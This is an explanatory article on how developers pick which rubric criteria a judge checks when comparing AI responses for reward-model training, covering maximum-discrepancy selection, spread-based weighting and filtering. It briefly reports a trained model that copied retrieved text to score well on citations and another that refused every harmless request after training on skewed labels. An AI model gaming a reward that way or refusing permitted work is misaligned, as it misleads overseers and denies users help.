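# Choosing which criteria to check when comparing AI responses on a limited annotation budget

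## Criteria, response pairs and the rating budget

Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude improve them largely by comparing responses. They generate two responses to the same prompt, have a rater (a person or another language model) decide which is better, and use thousands of these decisions to train the next version. Many developers now give the rater separate statements to check, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response encourages self-harm", rather than asking only for an overall verdict. A list can have a hundred or more statements, and checking all of them on every pair is expensive, so someone has to choose a few, and that choice can change which response is judged better.

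A *criterion*, also called a rule, principle or rubric item, is one statement that a response can satisfy or break. The *judge* is the person or language model that rates a response on a criterion. The *pool* is the set of all criteria available for selection, and the *budget* is the number of them that the judge may check for each pair of responses.

### Why raters work from separate criteria

Li, Gao and colleagues name two weaknesses of the single verdict in *RuleAdapter* (2025): people's opinions differ, and comparing two whole responses at once is hard. Mu, Helyar and colleagues report an example of the first in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). When OpenAI's raters ranked responses to users who had brought up self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to a user in another country. Where the instructions were vague,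 the raters relied on their own assumptions.

Language models have trouble with the single verdict too. Mu's team observed that a model judges more accurately when it answers one narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when it rates a response against a whole policy. Their largest judge agreed with the researchers' hand labels 93.6% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 82.9% on the broad criterion that a response be complete and accurate to 99.6% on threatening language. Part of that gap may exist only because few test responses contained threats, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right almost every time.

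Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They took answers to medical questions that practitioners had approved, made a damaged copy of each, and asked language models of several sizes to score both versions from 1 to 10. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when given a list of criteria written for that question, and the smallest judges gained the most. The judges read all the criteria together and gave one score, so the result supports having criteria more than rating each one separately. When the team trained models on the scores, the single score informed by criteria did better overall than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. The weighted sum did offer control and a record of why a response had won.

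Not every purpose needs a long list of criteria. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried steering a model with one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value. Mu and colleagues also concede that some qualities, such as the quality of an essay, are hard to split into items that a judge can check off.

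### One pair, from prompt to reward model

Suppose a user writes that a pan of oil has caught fire in the office kitchen. Response A says to turn off the heat, cover the pan, and never use water. Response B is friendlier and easier to read but leaves out the warning about water. The table gives each response an invented rating from 0 to 1 on six criteria paraphrased from a pool that Li's group published.

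| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces risk or harm to everyone involved | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Is simple and direct | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cites reliable sources | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Helps to manage a crisis | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Considers consequences | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Keeps a polite tone | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Swapping one criterion can reverse the result of a comparison, even when the responses and the judge stay the same. If the budget is five and the judge checks the first five rows, A averages 0.64 and B averages 0.50, so A wins. If the row on politeness replaces the row on harm, A averages 0.56 and B averages 0.60, so B wins.

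The general version needs little notation, which follows *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), the preprint of the RuleAdapter paper, with simplified symbols. Let $R$ be the size of the pool and $r$ the budget. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the ratings of responses A and B on criterion $i$, each between 0 and 1, and $S$ for the set of $r$ criteria that the judge checks. Response A wins if

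$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in S} a_i \;>\; \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in S} b_i,$$

and otherwise B wins, even on an exact tie. Since both sides carry the same factor $1/r$, only the sum of the *gaps* $a_i - b_i$ over the chosen criteria matters. A criterion on which the responses score the same, like the one about sources in the table, uses up budget and contributes nothing to the decision. All the chosen criteria also count equally, which is a choice: Gunjal and colleagues give an "essential" criterion a weight of 1.0 and an "optional" one 0.3.

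The record of which response won is the *preference label*. Developers use a collection of these labels to train a *reward model*, a language model that reads a prompt with a response and returns a single number. If it gives the two responses the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns them into a probability that A is the better one:

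$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training raises the probability the reward model assigns to the labelled winner by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability over all pairs. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

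Converting the ratings into a preference label discards the ratings. A response that won by 0.51 to 0.50 gets the same label as one that won by 0.9 to 0.1, and the label doesn't show which criteria the judge checked. A poor choice of criteria therefore gives the reward model a wrong label that looks like any other. Some methods skip the conversion to labels. Mu and colleagues, for instance, add a weighted sum of the judge's ratings to the reward during reinforcement learning.

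### How large the pools have been

Li and colleagues cite three earlier lists of criteria to show how long such lists had become: 19 safety categories from Peking University, 21 rules from OpenAI and 133 principles from Anthropic. The first two figures match their sources, though OpenAI's needs a qualification, and the third is harder to trace.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 categories of harm, from violence and cybercrime to copyright issues and animal abuse. Annotators assessed some 265,000 question-and-answer pairs against them. Some categories overlap: labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55. The team found that finer categories were harder to keep separate.

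OpenAI's paper lists 21 propositions and uses "rule" to mean a combination of propositions that puts a response in a rank such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". Many of the propositions concern the manner of a refusal more than any harm, such as whether it apologises, moralises or mentions a policy.

Li and colleagues attribute the figure of 133 principles to a single Anthropic paper in one passage and to three together in another. The earliest of the three, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), introduced the method of having a language model compare responses using written principles (a "constitution"), and it used only about ten. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two constitutions, Anthropic's own and one the team built from statements that 1,002 American adults had submitted and voted on. The team matched the two at 95 distinct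 ideas each and trained a separate model on each. The 133 is therefore best treated as Li and colleagues' own count. If it combines the two constitutions, no response was ever judged against all 133 principles.

Anthropic's principles also differ in form. The judge chooses the response that better fits a principle, such as the more respectful one, and doesn't rate either response on its own. Li's group wrote a pool of 100 criteria in similar wording but had the judge score each response separately, so the gap between the two scores can be measured. Gunjal and colleagues instead had a language model write 7 to 20 new criteria for each prompt.

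### What a pair costs, and who pays

Each criterion takes one rating per response, so a pair needs $2R$ ratings with the whole pool and $2r$ within the budget. At ten seconds a rating, a pool of 100 criteria would take a human annotator 33 minutes per pair (200 ratings), while a budget of five would take under two minutes (ten ratings). Li and colleagues trained their reward model on 1,000 pairs, which comes to 10,000 ratings at five criteria per pair. The full pool would have taken 200,000.

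Reusing ratings across pairs somewhat reduces the number needed per pair. To train their *selector*, a model that predicts from the text which criteria to check, Li's team rated six responses to each of roughly 5,000 prompts on all 100 criteria, or about three million ratings in total. Each response appeared in several of the 63,000 resulting pairs, so the average was about 48 ratings per pair.

When people do the rating, the budget is wages and time. Ji and colleagues employed more than 28 annotators, who worked jointly with an AI system. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* points out that a change in safety policy can make human feedback already collected obsolete. Mu's team discovered only after a training run that their human safety labels included too few examples of needless refusals ranked low. As a result, the first model they trained on those labels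 refused every harmless request in their evaluation set.

When a language model does the rating, the budget is the number of calls to that model. Li's judge was Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and Gunjal's was OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini. A cheaper judge can be less accurate. Across the four model sizes that Mu and colleagues tried, average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. A developer can also put the whole list of criteria into one call, as Gunjal's team did in the variant with a single score. That saves calls, but it asks the judge a question with many parts, and Mu's team found that judges answer such questions less accurately.

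### Three simple ways to spend the budget

**Checking every criterion** is necessary for some uses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a dataset in which an answer counts as safe only if it is clear of all 14 harm categories, so checking only some of them cannot establish that an answer is safe. When two responses are compared by average rating, checking the full list is expensive, and small rating errors can add up to hide a real difference. Suppose A beats B by a full point on one criterion and the two are equal on the other 99, but the judge is slightly inconsistent, so each of those 99 measured gaps varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of the 99 errors then has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the real difference, and B wins about one time in six. Overlapping criteria also distort the average, because a fault that falls under two of them counts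 twice. Even so, in Li and colleagues' own test, the full pool did better than either of the two cheaper policies below.

**Using one fixed subset** costs $2r$ per pair and holds every pair to the same standard, which makes results easy to compare. But its errors are systematic. For example, five criteria about violence and crime will miss a breach of privacy in every pair where one occurs, and more data will not correct that. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a generic list applied to all prompts did worse than criteria written for each prompt, because it missed what particular questions required. Mu's team used an approach between these two, with a separate fixed list for each kind of response they wanted: 15 propositions for a flat refusal, 18 for a gentle one and 13 for compliance.

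**Draw criteria at random.** Bai and colleagues had their model criticise and revise its own responses repeatedly, each time according to a principle drawn at random from the constitution. In the later comparison stage, their judge chose between two responses according to a single principle. Li and colleagues describe the whole approach as random selection and used a version of it, five random criteria for each pair, as a baseline. Over many pairs a random draw gives every criterion its turn, so no type of fault escapes for good. On any single pair it is wasteful. If two responses differ on ten criteria out of 100, a draw of five misses all ten with probability

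$$\binom{90}{5}\Big/\binom{100}{5} \approx 0.58,$$

and in those cases judge error or the tie rule decides the label. If only one criterion separates the responses, the draw finds it 5% of the time. Li and colleagues compare this to a court that picks statutes at random and ends up applying traffic law to a cybercrime.

None of these policies uses the two responses to choose which criteria to check. Li and colleagues instead propose maximum-discrepancy selection, which for each pair picks the $r$ criteria on which the ratings differ most.

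## What makes a criterion discriminating

A criterion discriminates when the responses under comparison receive different ratings on it. This depends as much on the responses as on the criterion's wording. "Is simple and direct" separates a short answer from a rambling one, but doesn't help with two short answers. Researchers measure discrimination in two ways, depending on whether they have one pair of responses or a larger group.

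### Gap and spread

For one pair of responses, we can measure how discriminating a criterion is by the gap or by the gap's absolute size, called the discrepancy. In the burning pan example, the discrepancy is 0.4 on politeness and zero on citing sources.

For a group of responses to the same prompt, the measure is the spread of their ratings, usually the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. If every rating is a pass (1) or a fail (0), the spread depends only on the pass rate $p$, the share of responses that satisfy the criterion. The average rating is then $p$. A passing response lies $1-p$ above the average and a failing one lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

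$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.25, the largest value it can take. At $p = 0.99$ it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

If a criterion has pass rate $p$, the chance that one of two responses drawn at random from a large group passes and the other fails is $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of the pass/fail result.

| Pass rate | Variance | Standard deviation | Pairs with different verdicts |
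|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Spread therefore predicts how well a criterion will separate a pair that nobody has rated yet, while the gap measures how well it separates a particular pair once rated. The two can differ widely. A criterion with a pass rate of 0.99 fails to separate 98% of pairs, but in the other 2% its gap is 1, the largest possible. A criterion with a pass rate of 0.5 has the highest possible spread and still fails to separate half of all pairs.

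Variance and standard deviation rank pass-or-fail criteria in the same order, so a developer who only wants the top few can use either. The choice matters when the developer weights criteria by their spread. A criterion with a pass rate of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.99 under variance, but only about five times as much under standard deviation.

### Relevance, importance and validity

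Discrimination is easy to confuse with other good qualities in a criterion, and the burning pan shows how they come apart.

A criterion can be highly relevant to the prompt without discriminating between the responses. Suppose the pool contains "does not tell the user to pour water on burning oil", and neither response gives that advice. Both pass, so the gap is zero. Skipping this check won't change which response is judged better, but it is still needed to determine whether either response is safe to send.

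A criterion can discriminate well between two responses and still be unimportant. Say response B ends with a friendly sign-off and response A doesn't. On the criterion "has a friendly closing line", B leads by a full point, twice the 0.5 by which A leads on reducing harm, so B scores higher on the two combined if they have equal weights. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) separates importance from discrimination. The points that a rubric's author assigns to a criterion express how much it should count, while a discrimination parameter expresses how sharply its pass rate rises with the quality of the response.

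Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a criterion's weight and its variance across responses diverge in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. They took 1,300 prompts whose criteria already had human-assigned weights, had two open-weight models write several responses to each prompt, and had a judge rate every response on every criterion. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were *saturated* (every response passed), and another 20% to 33% were *dead* (no response passed), so roughly half of the criteria did not distinguish between responses. The human weights had essentially no correlation with the variance, and about half of the criteria with the highest weights had a variance of zero.

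Validity is the hardest of the three to see from the ratings. A criterion is valid if meeting it makes a response better and its ratings reflect the response rather than the judge's mistakes. If every response satisfies a criterion but the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the recorded pass rate is 0.9, the variance is 0.09, and 18% of pairs show a full-point gap that doesn't exist. A criterion for a real fault that occurs in one response in a hundred, rated without error, has a variance of only 0.0099. Ranking criteria by variance would therefore put the first criterion well ahead of the second, even though all of the first one's variance comes from judge error.

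An error rate of that size is realistic. Tyagi and colleagues' judges agreed with a more careful reference judge on 91% to 94% of verdicts. Not all of the disagreements are random, but a consistent bias is no better. The team acknowledges that such a bias would carry over into any weights computed from the verdicts.

### Removing criteria that never separate anything

The simplest way to use spread is to delete the criteria that have none. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. A language model wrote 12,920 pass-or-fail criteria, about 13 per conversation. Sixteen chat models then answered, and three judges from different companies rated the answers.

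The team then applied five filters. It removed a criterion as trivial if all 16 models passed it and as impossible if all 16 failed it, based on the judges' majority verdict. It removed a criterion as misaligned if the two best models failed it while the worst one passed. To catch judge noise, it had one judge rate one model's answers three times at the minimum randomness setting, and removed every criterion whose verdict changed between runs. The last filter removed any question that had no criteria left. The filters removed 4,512 criteria, or 34.9%, and 19 questions.

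After filtering, the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard rose from 2.22 to 3.26 points out of 100, a 47% increase that the team describes as better discriminative power. Most of this increase is a change of scale. A score is the percentage of criteria passed, so removing criteria that every model passes or every model fails shrinks the denominator and widens every gap in percentage points. In absolute numbers, neighbouring models differed by about 287 criteria before filtering (2.22% of 12,920) and about 274 after it (3.26% of 8,408). The filters didn't add any separation, but they kept about 96% of it with 35% fewer criteria, which makes them very worthwhile for anyone who pays by the rating.

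Filtering out the trivial criteria also made the ranking slightly more consistent across judges. Before filtering, the two judges that differed most gave 14 of the 16 models the same rank. After filtering, all the judges agreed on all 16. Unanimity on individual verdicts fell from 87.6% to 83.8%, because the trivial criteria had been the easy ones to agree on.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. The team measured it on the same 16 models whose answers it had used to decide which criteria to delete. The misaligned filter also removes evidence against the existing ranking, which may account for some of the extra agreement. The team lists a comparison with human judgements as future work.

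### Keeping the criteria with the widest spread

A benchmark needs filtering only once, but responses keep changing during training, so a criterion that separated them last week may not separate them today. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *DR Tulu* by replacing criteria during training. Their model searches the web and writes long answers with citations. At each training step it writes several answers to a question, and a second language model reads them side by side and proposes new criteria. Some reward a strength that the existing criteria miss, and others penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to score well on citations.

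A judge then rates every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The system deletes criteria with zero variance, ranks the rest by standard deviation, and keeps a fixed number from the top. This is close to maximum-discrepancy selection, but with a group of responses instead of a pair. The fixed limit is meant to control the amount of judging, but it only reduces judging after selection, because the judge has to rate the whole group on a criterion before its spread is known.

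Reinforcement learning with these criteria raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. That gain reflects the whole training stage, which also rewarded formatting, searching and citing, so it is weak evidence of the ranking rule's own effect.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the parts separately and provides better evidence on that point. In its system, one model learns both to answer questions and to write criteria for judging the answers. For each question, the model writes eight answers and four candidate sets of criteria. A criterion counts as discriminating if the standard deviation of its ratings across the eight answers is above zero.

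Guan's team added two checks to spread, because a criterion can separate responses while requiring something that nobody should want. First, a frozen copy of the original model screens each criterion for factual errors, unsupported requirements and redundancy. Second, peer consensus is measured by scoring the answers with each set of criteria and correlating the result with the average scores from the other sets. The model gets a higher reward for writing criteria that pass the screening, separate the answers and agree with the other sets, but the reward for separating answers shrinks if many of the proposed criteria are invalid.

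The team removed one component at a time and retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. HealthBench and LLMEval-Med are both medical benchmarks.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Fixed criteria only | 38.89 | 52.95 |
| Full system | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| Without the reward for discrimination | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| Without the validity check | 43.13 | 47.81 |
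| Without peer consensus | 40.80 | 50.16 |

Without the reward for discrimination, the system did no better on HealthBench than a fixed list of criteria, so nearly all of its advantage there depended on that reward. In this experiment, though, the reward helped only when combined with the validity check. Without the check, the system did worse than the untrained model on LLMEval-Med.

A human audit explains the second result. Three annotators with experience of medical criteria examined the final lists for 20 prompts. With the validity check, 5.10% of the criteria were invalid. Without it, 39.06% were invalid, and 15.63% of all the criteria conflicted with medical facts. The invalid criteria remained even though the system rewards spread and consensus. Peer consensus is a weak defence against such errors because all four sets come from the same model and can share its mistakes. Guan and colleagues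 say that agreement does not establish correctness.

### Using spread as a weight

Instead of deleting criteria, one can keep them all and adjust each one's weight according to its spread. The argument for this comes from how these teams train their models. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and training rewards each response for scoring above the group's average. A criterion that every response satisfies adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out of the comparison with the average, whatever its weight.

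The method that Tyagi and colleagues built on this observation, called POW3R, starts from the human weights and multiplies each by a factor. Write $g_j$ for the standard deviation of criterion $j$ across the group (with a small constant added to the variance), and $\bar g$ for the weighted average of these values over the criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. The factor moves towards

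$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},$$

but never below 0.67 or above 1.5. It covers a fifth of the remaining distance after each pass through the data. The method then rescales the weights so that each category keeps its share of the total.

In a category with two criteria of equal human weight, half the responses might pass the first and all of them the second. The formula then gives 1.48 for the first criterion and 0.52 for the second, which the lower limit raises to 0.67. After rescaling, the weights move from an even split to about 69% for the first and 31% for the second.

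POW3R beat fixed weights on average score in all six combinations of model and dataset. Part of that improvement came from balancing the categories, which the team also tested alone. Spread added another 0.8 to 2.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The improvement in speed was larger. On one model, POW3R needed a quarter to two-fifths as many steps as fixed weights to reach the same scores.

*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) uses a related scheme called DIVA (discriminative variance weighting). It prioritizes the checklist items that best distinguish quality across a pool of candidate responses, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the reward. The paper reports an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares responses. This figure is for the complete method, including its prompt-specific checklists, and not for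 the weighting alone.

As Yazdani and colleagues point out, POW3R and DIVA both judge every criterion and then combine the verdicts as a weighted sum. Neither method therefore reduces the number of ratings. POW3R and DIVA show that spread carries useful information for training, but not how to get that information within a budget.

Some teams adjust each criterion's weight according to how much room for improvement is left. *Focal Reward* (2026) does this and proves that, under its local approximation, fixed weights fall short whenever that room differs between criteria. Room for improvement and spread are both zero for a saturated criterion, but a criterion that every response fails has the most room for improvement and no spread. A teacher might well want to work on that criterion, but it can't help pick the better of two responses because both fail it.

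### Choosing by relevance instead

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) select criteria by relevance to the prompt and ignore spread. They grouped thousands of physician-written criteria from HealthBench by meaning and had experts refine the groups, which produced 29 general criteria. For each new prompt, a language model scores all 29 for relevance on a five-point scale and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For example, it keeps a criterion about the layout of clinical notes if the user wants a clinical note, but not if the user wants a diagnosis.

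The team tested the selection step by comparing it with using all 29 criteria every time. The table gives five models' scores on three sets of health questions, with each answer marked against criteria that experts wrote for that question.

| Model | Health data: all 29 | Health data: selected | Hard questions: all 29 | Hard questions: selected | CSEDB: all 29 | CSEDB: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
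| Qwen3-8B | 0.051 | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.263 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.073 | 0.196 | 0.393 | 0.476 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.328 | 0.445 | 0.136 | 0.198 | 0.244 | 0.388 |
| o3 | 0.391 | 0.509 | 0.291 | 0.368 | 0.445 | 0.615 |
| GPT-5 | 0.486 | 0.597 | 0.397 | 0.429 | 0.491 | 0.568 |

Selecting criteria helped in all 15 comparisons, and the smallest model gained most on the health-data questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant criteria, which add constraints that don't fit the conversation and weaken the guidance from relevant ones.

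The result is strong evidence against applying a general list of criteria indiscriminately. It doesn't show that relevance is a better guide than spread, because the team compared relevance with no selection. For GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, the team also put the criteria in the prompt as advice on how to write a good answer, which is different from using them to compare two finished answers. Advice can be useful even when every response would follow it, but a criterion that every response satisfies doesn't help to compare them.

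The large practical advantage of relevance is that a model can assess it from the prompt alone, before any response exists, so choosing the criteria uses none of the rating budget. However, some of the budget then goes to criteria that fit the prompt perfectly but don't separate the responses, like the one about pouring water on burning oil.

### When every response satisfies a safeguard

One objection to selecting criteria by spread is that it can drop those that guard against serious faults. Every response may satisfy a criterion because the model has learned to avoid such a fault, and checking the criterion may be what keeps the model avoiding it. For example, "Does not encourage self-harm" should have a variance close to zero in any well-trained assistant, but that doesn't make the check unnecessary, since a later response could still violate it.

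Tyagi and colleagues have the most developed answer. They separate what should matter in the final answer from what can teach the model now, and let spread influence only the second. Evaluation still uses the full human weights. In training, the lower limit of 0.67 keeps a saturated criterion from ever disappearing.

Reducing the weight does no harm while every response passes, because the criterion cancels out of the comparison. The weight starts to matter when one response breaks the rule, which is also when it is lowest. In the example with two criteria, the first violation would lower that response's score by about 38% less than under the human weights. The weight recovers slowly and only partly as violations become more common. If one response in 16 fails, the factor approaches 0.83, so a fault stays underweighted for as long as it is rare.

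The team's results are somewhat reassuring. Most of the writing-style criteria were already satisfied before training, and performance on them held up under POW3R, ending slightly above the versions with fixed weights. On HealthBench, the share of responses that satisfied every criterion was 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than under the best alternative for two of the three models, which is too small a difference to support a firm conclusion. No experiment tested a safety criterion.

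*RuACT* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a milder, simplified version of POW3R that multiplies each weight by $1 + 2p(1-p)$. A saturated criterion keeps its original weight, but its relative weight still falls because a criterion at $p = 0.5$ gets 1.5 times its own. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead uses a form of importance weighting that sorts criteria by severity and, while preserving that order, shifts weight towards the ones the model still fails.

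The two systems that rewrite their criteria during training each protect an original list from deletion. Shao and colleagues keep the criteria they generated from web searches before training and delete only newer ones. Guan and colleagues protect their base criteria in the same way. A safeguard is therefore protected only if it was on the original list. The newer criteria include the penalties for unwanted behaviour, and the deletion rule in *DR Tulu* removes a penalty for copying text as soon as no answer in the group copies anything. If the copying returns, nothing penalises it until the second model detects it and proposes the criterion again.

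Prosa has no protected list of criteria that its filters must keep. Malaquias Junior and colleagues froze the filtered set so that anyone can test a new model under identical conditions. If a 17th model breaks a rule that the first 16 all followed, it loses no points because the filters removed that rule. This is acceptable in a benchmark meant to rank models, but a high score is not evidence that a model meets basic requirements.

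A judge comparing a single pair on a budget must either check a criterion or skip it, and can't give it a reduced weight instead. Skipping a safeguard is harmless if both responses satisfy it. It does damage when a developer has dropped the safeguard because responses nearly always pass, but this pair contains the one response in a hundred that fails. That failure shows up only in the difference between these two responses on the safeguard, not in how much past responses varied.

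## Maximum-discrepancy selection, step by step

For each pair of responses, maximum-discrepancy selection uses a trained model to pick five criteria by looking for the biggest differences between the two. Li and colleagues described the method in a January 2025 preprint, presented it under the same title at an ICLR workshop, and published it at ICML that July as *RuleAdapter*. The formula, rating scale, training details and examples below all come from the preprint. The lay summary of the ICML version describes the same procedure.

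### Rating the responses

The judge, Llama3-70B, reads one criterion together with the prompt and one response. It must answer "Yes" if the response follows the criterion, "No" if it doesn't, and "Irrelevant" if the conversation has nothing to do with the criterion. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and Li's team uses those probabilities instead of the answer itself:

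$$\text{rating} = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No}).$$

If the judge puts 84% on "Yes", 4% on "No" and 12% on "Irrelevant", the rating is 0.80. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so a gap can be as large as 2. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts a rating to the 0-to-1 scale used so far and halves every gap.

The team arrived at this scale after two simpler ones failed. When they asked the judge for a number between 0 and 1, it mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. Gaps between these scores are also mostly 0, 0.5 or 1, so dozens of criteria can tie for five places.

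They then tried reading only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This gave finer ratings, but the ratings were erratic when a criterion had no bearing on the conversation, such as one about protecting animals applied to a question about cybercrime. Because the judge had to choose between "Yes" and "No", it might put 70% on "Yes" for one response and 40% for the other, a sizeable gap on a criterion that was irrelevant to both.

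The judge can instead put that probability on the third answer, "Irrelevant". If it puts 90% there for both responses, only 10% is left for "Yes" and "No", so each rating lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the gap can't exceed 0.2.

A rating of zero can therefore mean either that the judge considers the criterion irrelevant or that it is undecided between "Yes" and "No". A response that never mentions the criterion's topic can score about 0, while one that violates the criterion scores close to −1. If the other response clearly satisfies the criterion, the gap is about 1 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

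### Choosing five criteria and labelling the pair

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the ratings of responses A and B on criterion $i$, and let $c_i$ be the similarity between the criterion and the prompt, which is the measure of relevance. Each criterion gets the score

$$q_i = |a_i - b_i| + \gamma\, c_i,$$

where $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number that the developer sets to control how much relevance counts. The chosen set $S$ is the one with the highest total score among all sets of $r$ criteria:

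$$S = \underset{|S'| = r}{\arg\max} \sum_{i \in S'} \bigl(|a_i - b_i| + \gamma\, c_i\bigr).$$

Sorting the 100 criteria by $q_i$ and taking the top five gives the best set, because each criterion contributes a separate term to the sum. There is therefore no need to search the roughly 75 million possible sets of five. Because the terms are separate, the formula also ignores overlap between criteria, although the team had removed near-duplicates from the pool beforehand.

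The label favours the response with the higher average rating on the chosen criteria, as in the first section's formula. The absolute value is used only for selection, so that criteria favouring either response can be chosen. The averages then reflect which response each criterion favours.

The burning pan example illustrates both stages. With $\gamma = 0$ and a budget of five, the formula drops only the criterion on citing sources, where the gap is zero. The remaining five include reducing harm, which favours A by 0.5, and politeness, which favours B by 0.4. A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.64, so A wins, as it would if the judge checked all six.

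Li and colleagues call the chosen criteria the "most important" in the preprint's abstract and the "most critical" in the conference abstract. The formula contains a gap and a text similarity but no term for how serious it is to break a criterion, so neither phrase means that the chosen criteria should count more.

### How much the relevance term can do

The relevance term is meant to stop the method from selecting a criterion because of a large but meaningless gap. It does this by favouring criteria whose subject is close to the prompt's. The "Irrelevant" answer also guards against this problem, by shrinking the gap itself.

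The team tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 10 and chose 2, which gave the best benchmark score. The effect of $\gamma$ depends on how much the similarities vary. In the preprint's example of a handbook for the armed forces, they range from 0.10 to 0.28. At $\gamma = 2$, the most relevant criterion therefore has an advantage of $2 \times 0.18 = 0.36$ over the least relevant one. That can decide between criteria with similar gaps, but a criterion with no gap still loses to one whose gap is 0.5. At $\gamma = 10$, the advantage is 1.8, nearly the largest gap that the rating scale allows, so the method mostly selects criteria that match the prompt's topic.

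Whether ratings run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1 affects the selection when $\gamma$ is above zero. Moving to the shorter scale halves the gaps but leaves the similarities unchanged, so anyone who copies the method with ratings from 0 to 1 needs $\gamma = 1$ to get the same choices that Li and colleagues got with $\gamma = 2$. Their claim that the scale makes no difference to the comparison is true of the averaging step.

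### The armed-forces handbook

The example prompt asks for a two-page handbook of best practices for the armed forces' public relations on social media. Response A covers clear guidelines, transparency, consistency, engagement, security and privacy, professionalism and visuals. Response B has sections on strategy and creating content, with advice to set goals, know the audience and use hashtags. The table lists the five chosen criteria, followed by one that the method left out.

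| Criterion | Absolute gap | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes awareness of privacy rights | 0.97 | Yes |
| Promotes cybersecurity measures | 0.93 | Yes |
| Supports privacy-preserving practices | 0.77 | Yes |
| Demonstrates creativity and original thought | 0.77 | Yes |
| Guards user privacy diligently | 0.57 | Yes |
| Emphasises authenticity and integrity in digital interactions | 0.00025 | No |

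The authenticity criterion is one of the most relevant in the pool, with a similarity of 0.27 when the maximum is 0.28. But both responses recommend being authentic and transparent, so the judge rated them almost identically on it. At $\gamma = 2$, the authenticity criterion scores $0.00025 + 0.54$, or about 0.54. The criterion on guarding privacy scores at least $0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77$, even if its similarity is the lowest in the pool. A method that chose by relevance alone would very likely have picked authenticity.

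Response A won. The preprint gives the sizes of the gaps without their signs, but it explains that only A mentions privacy and security, so those four criteria presumably favour A. If creativity does too, A's average is higher by $4.01/5$, or about 0.80. If creativity favours B, A still leads by about 0.49.

Three of the five criteria are about privacy and a fourth is about cybersecurity, so a single bullet point in A largely decides the comparison. B may not have neglected the subject, because the team capped every response at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and both handbooks stop partway through. B breaks off at the heading of a section on engagement, and the missing text might have covered security. The largest gaps may therefore partly reflect the order in which each model covered its topics.

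The preprint's other two examples are less convincing. In one, the user asks the model to talk like Chandler, the wisecracking character in the sitcom *Friends*. Response A is cheerful, and response B greets the user with sarcasm. The three largest gaps, 1.76, 1.61 and 1.47, are on being rude, being judgemental and keeping a polite tone, and A wins. But sarcasm is a large part of the manner the user asked for. The method correctly found where the responses differ, but its formula doesn't account for whether the user would want a criterion satisfied. The similarity term doesn't either, since it only compares subject matter.

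The remaining example asks for topics for a short video about pets. The five chosen criteria have smaller gaps, from 0.53 to 0.61, and one of the criteria is about privacy, which neither response mentions. Li's team explains the choice by noting that only B mentions pet therapy and pet safety. This accounts for the criteria on mental well-being and safety but not the one on privacy, where the gap looks like judge error that remained despite both defences.

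### The gaps come too late to save any ratings

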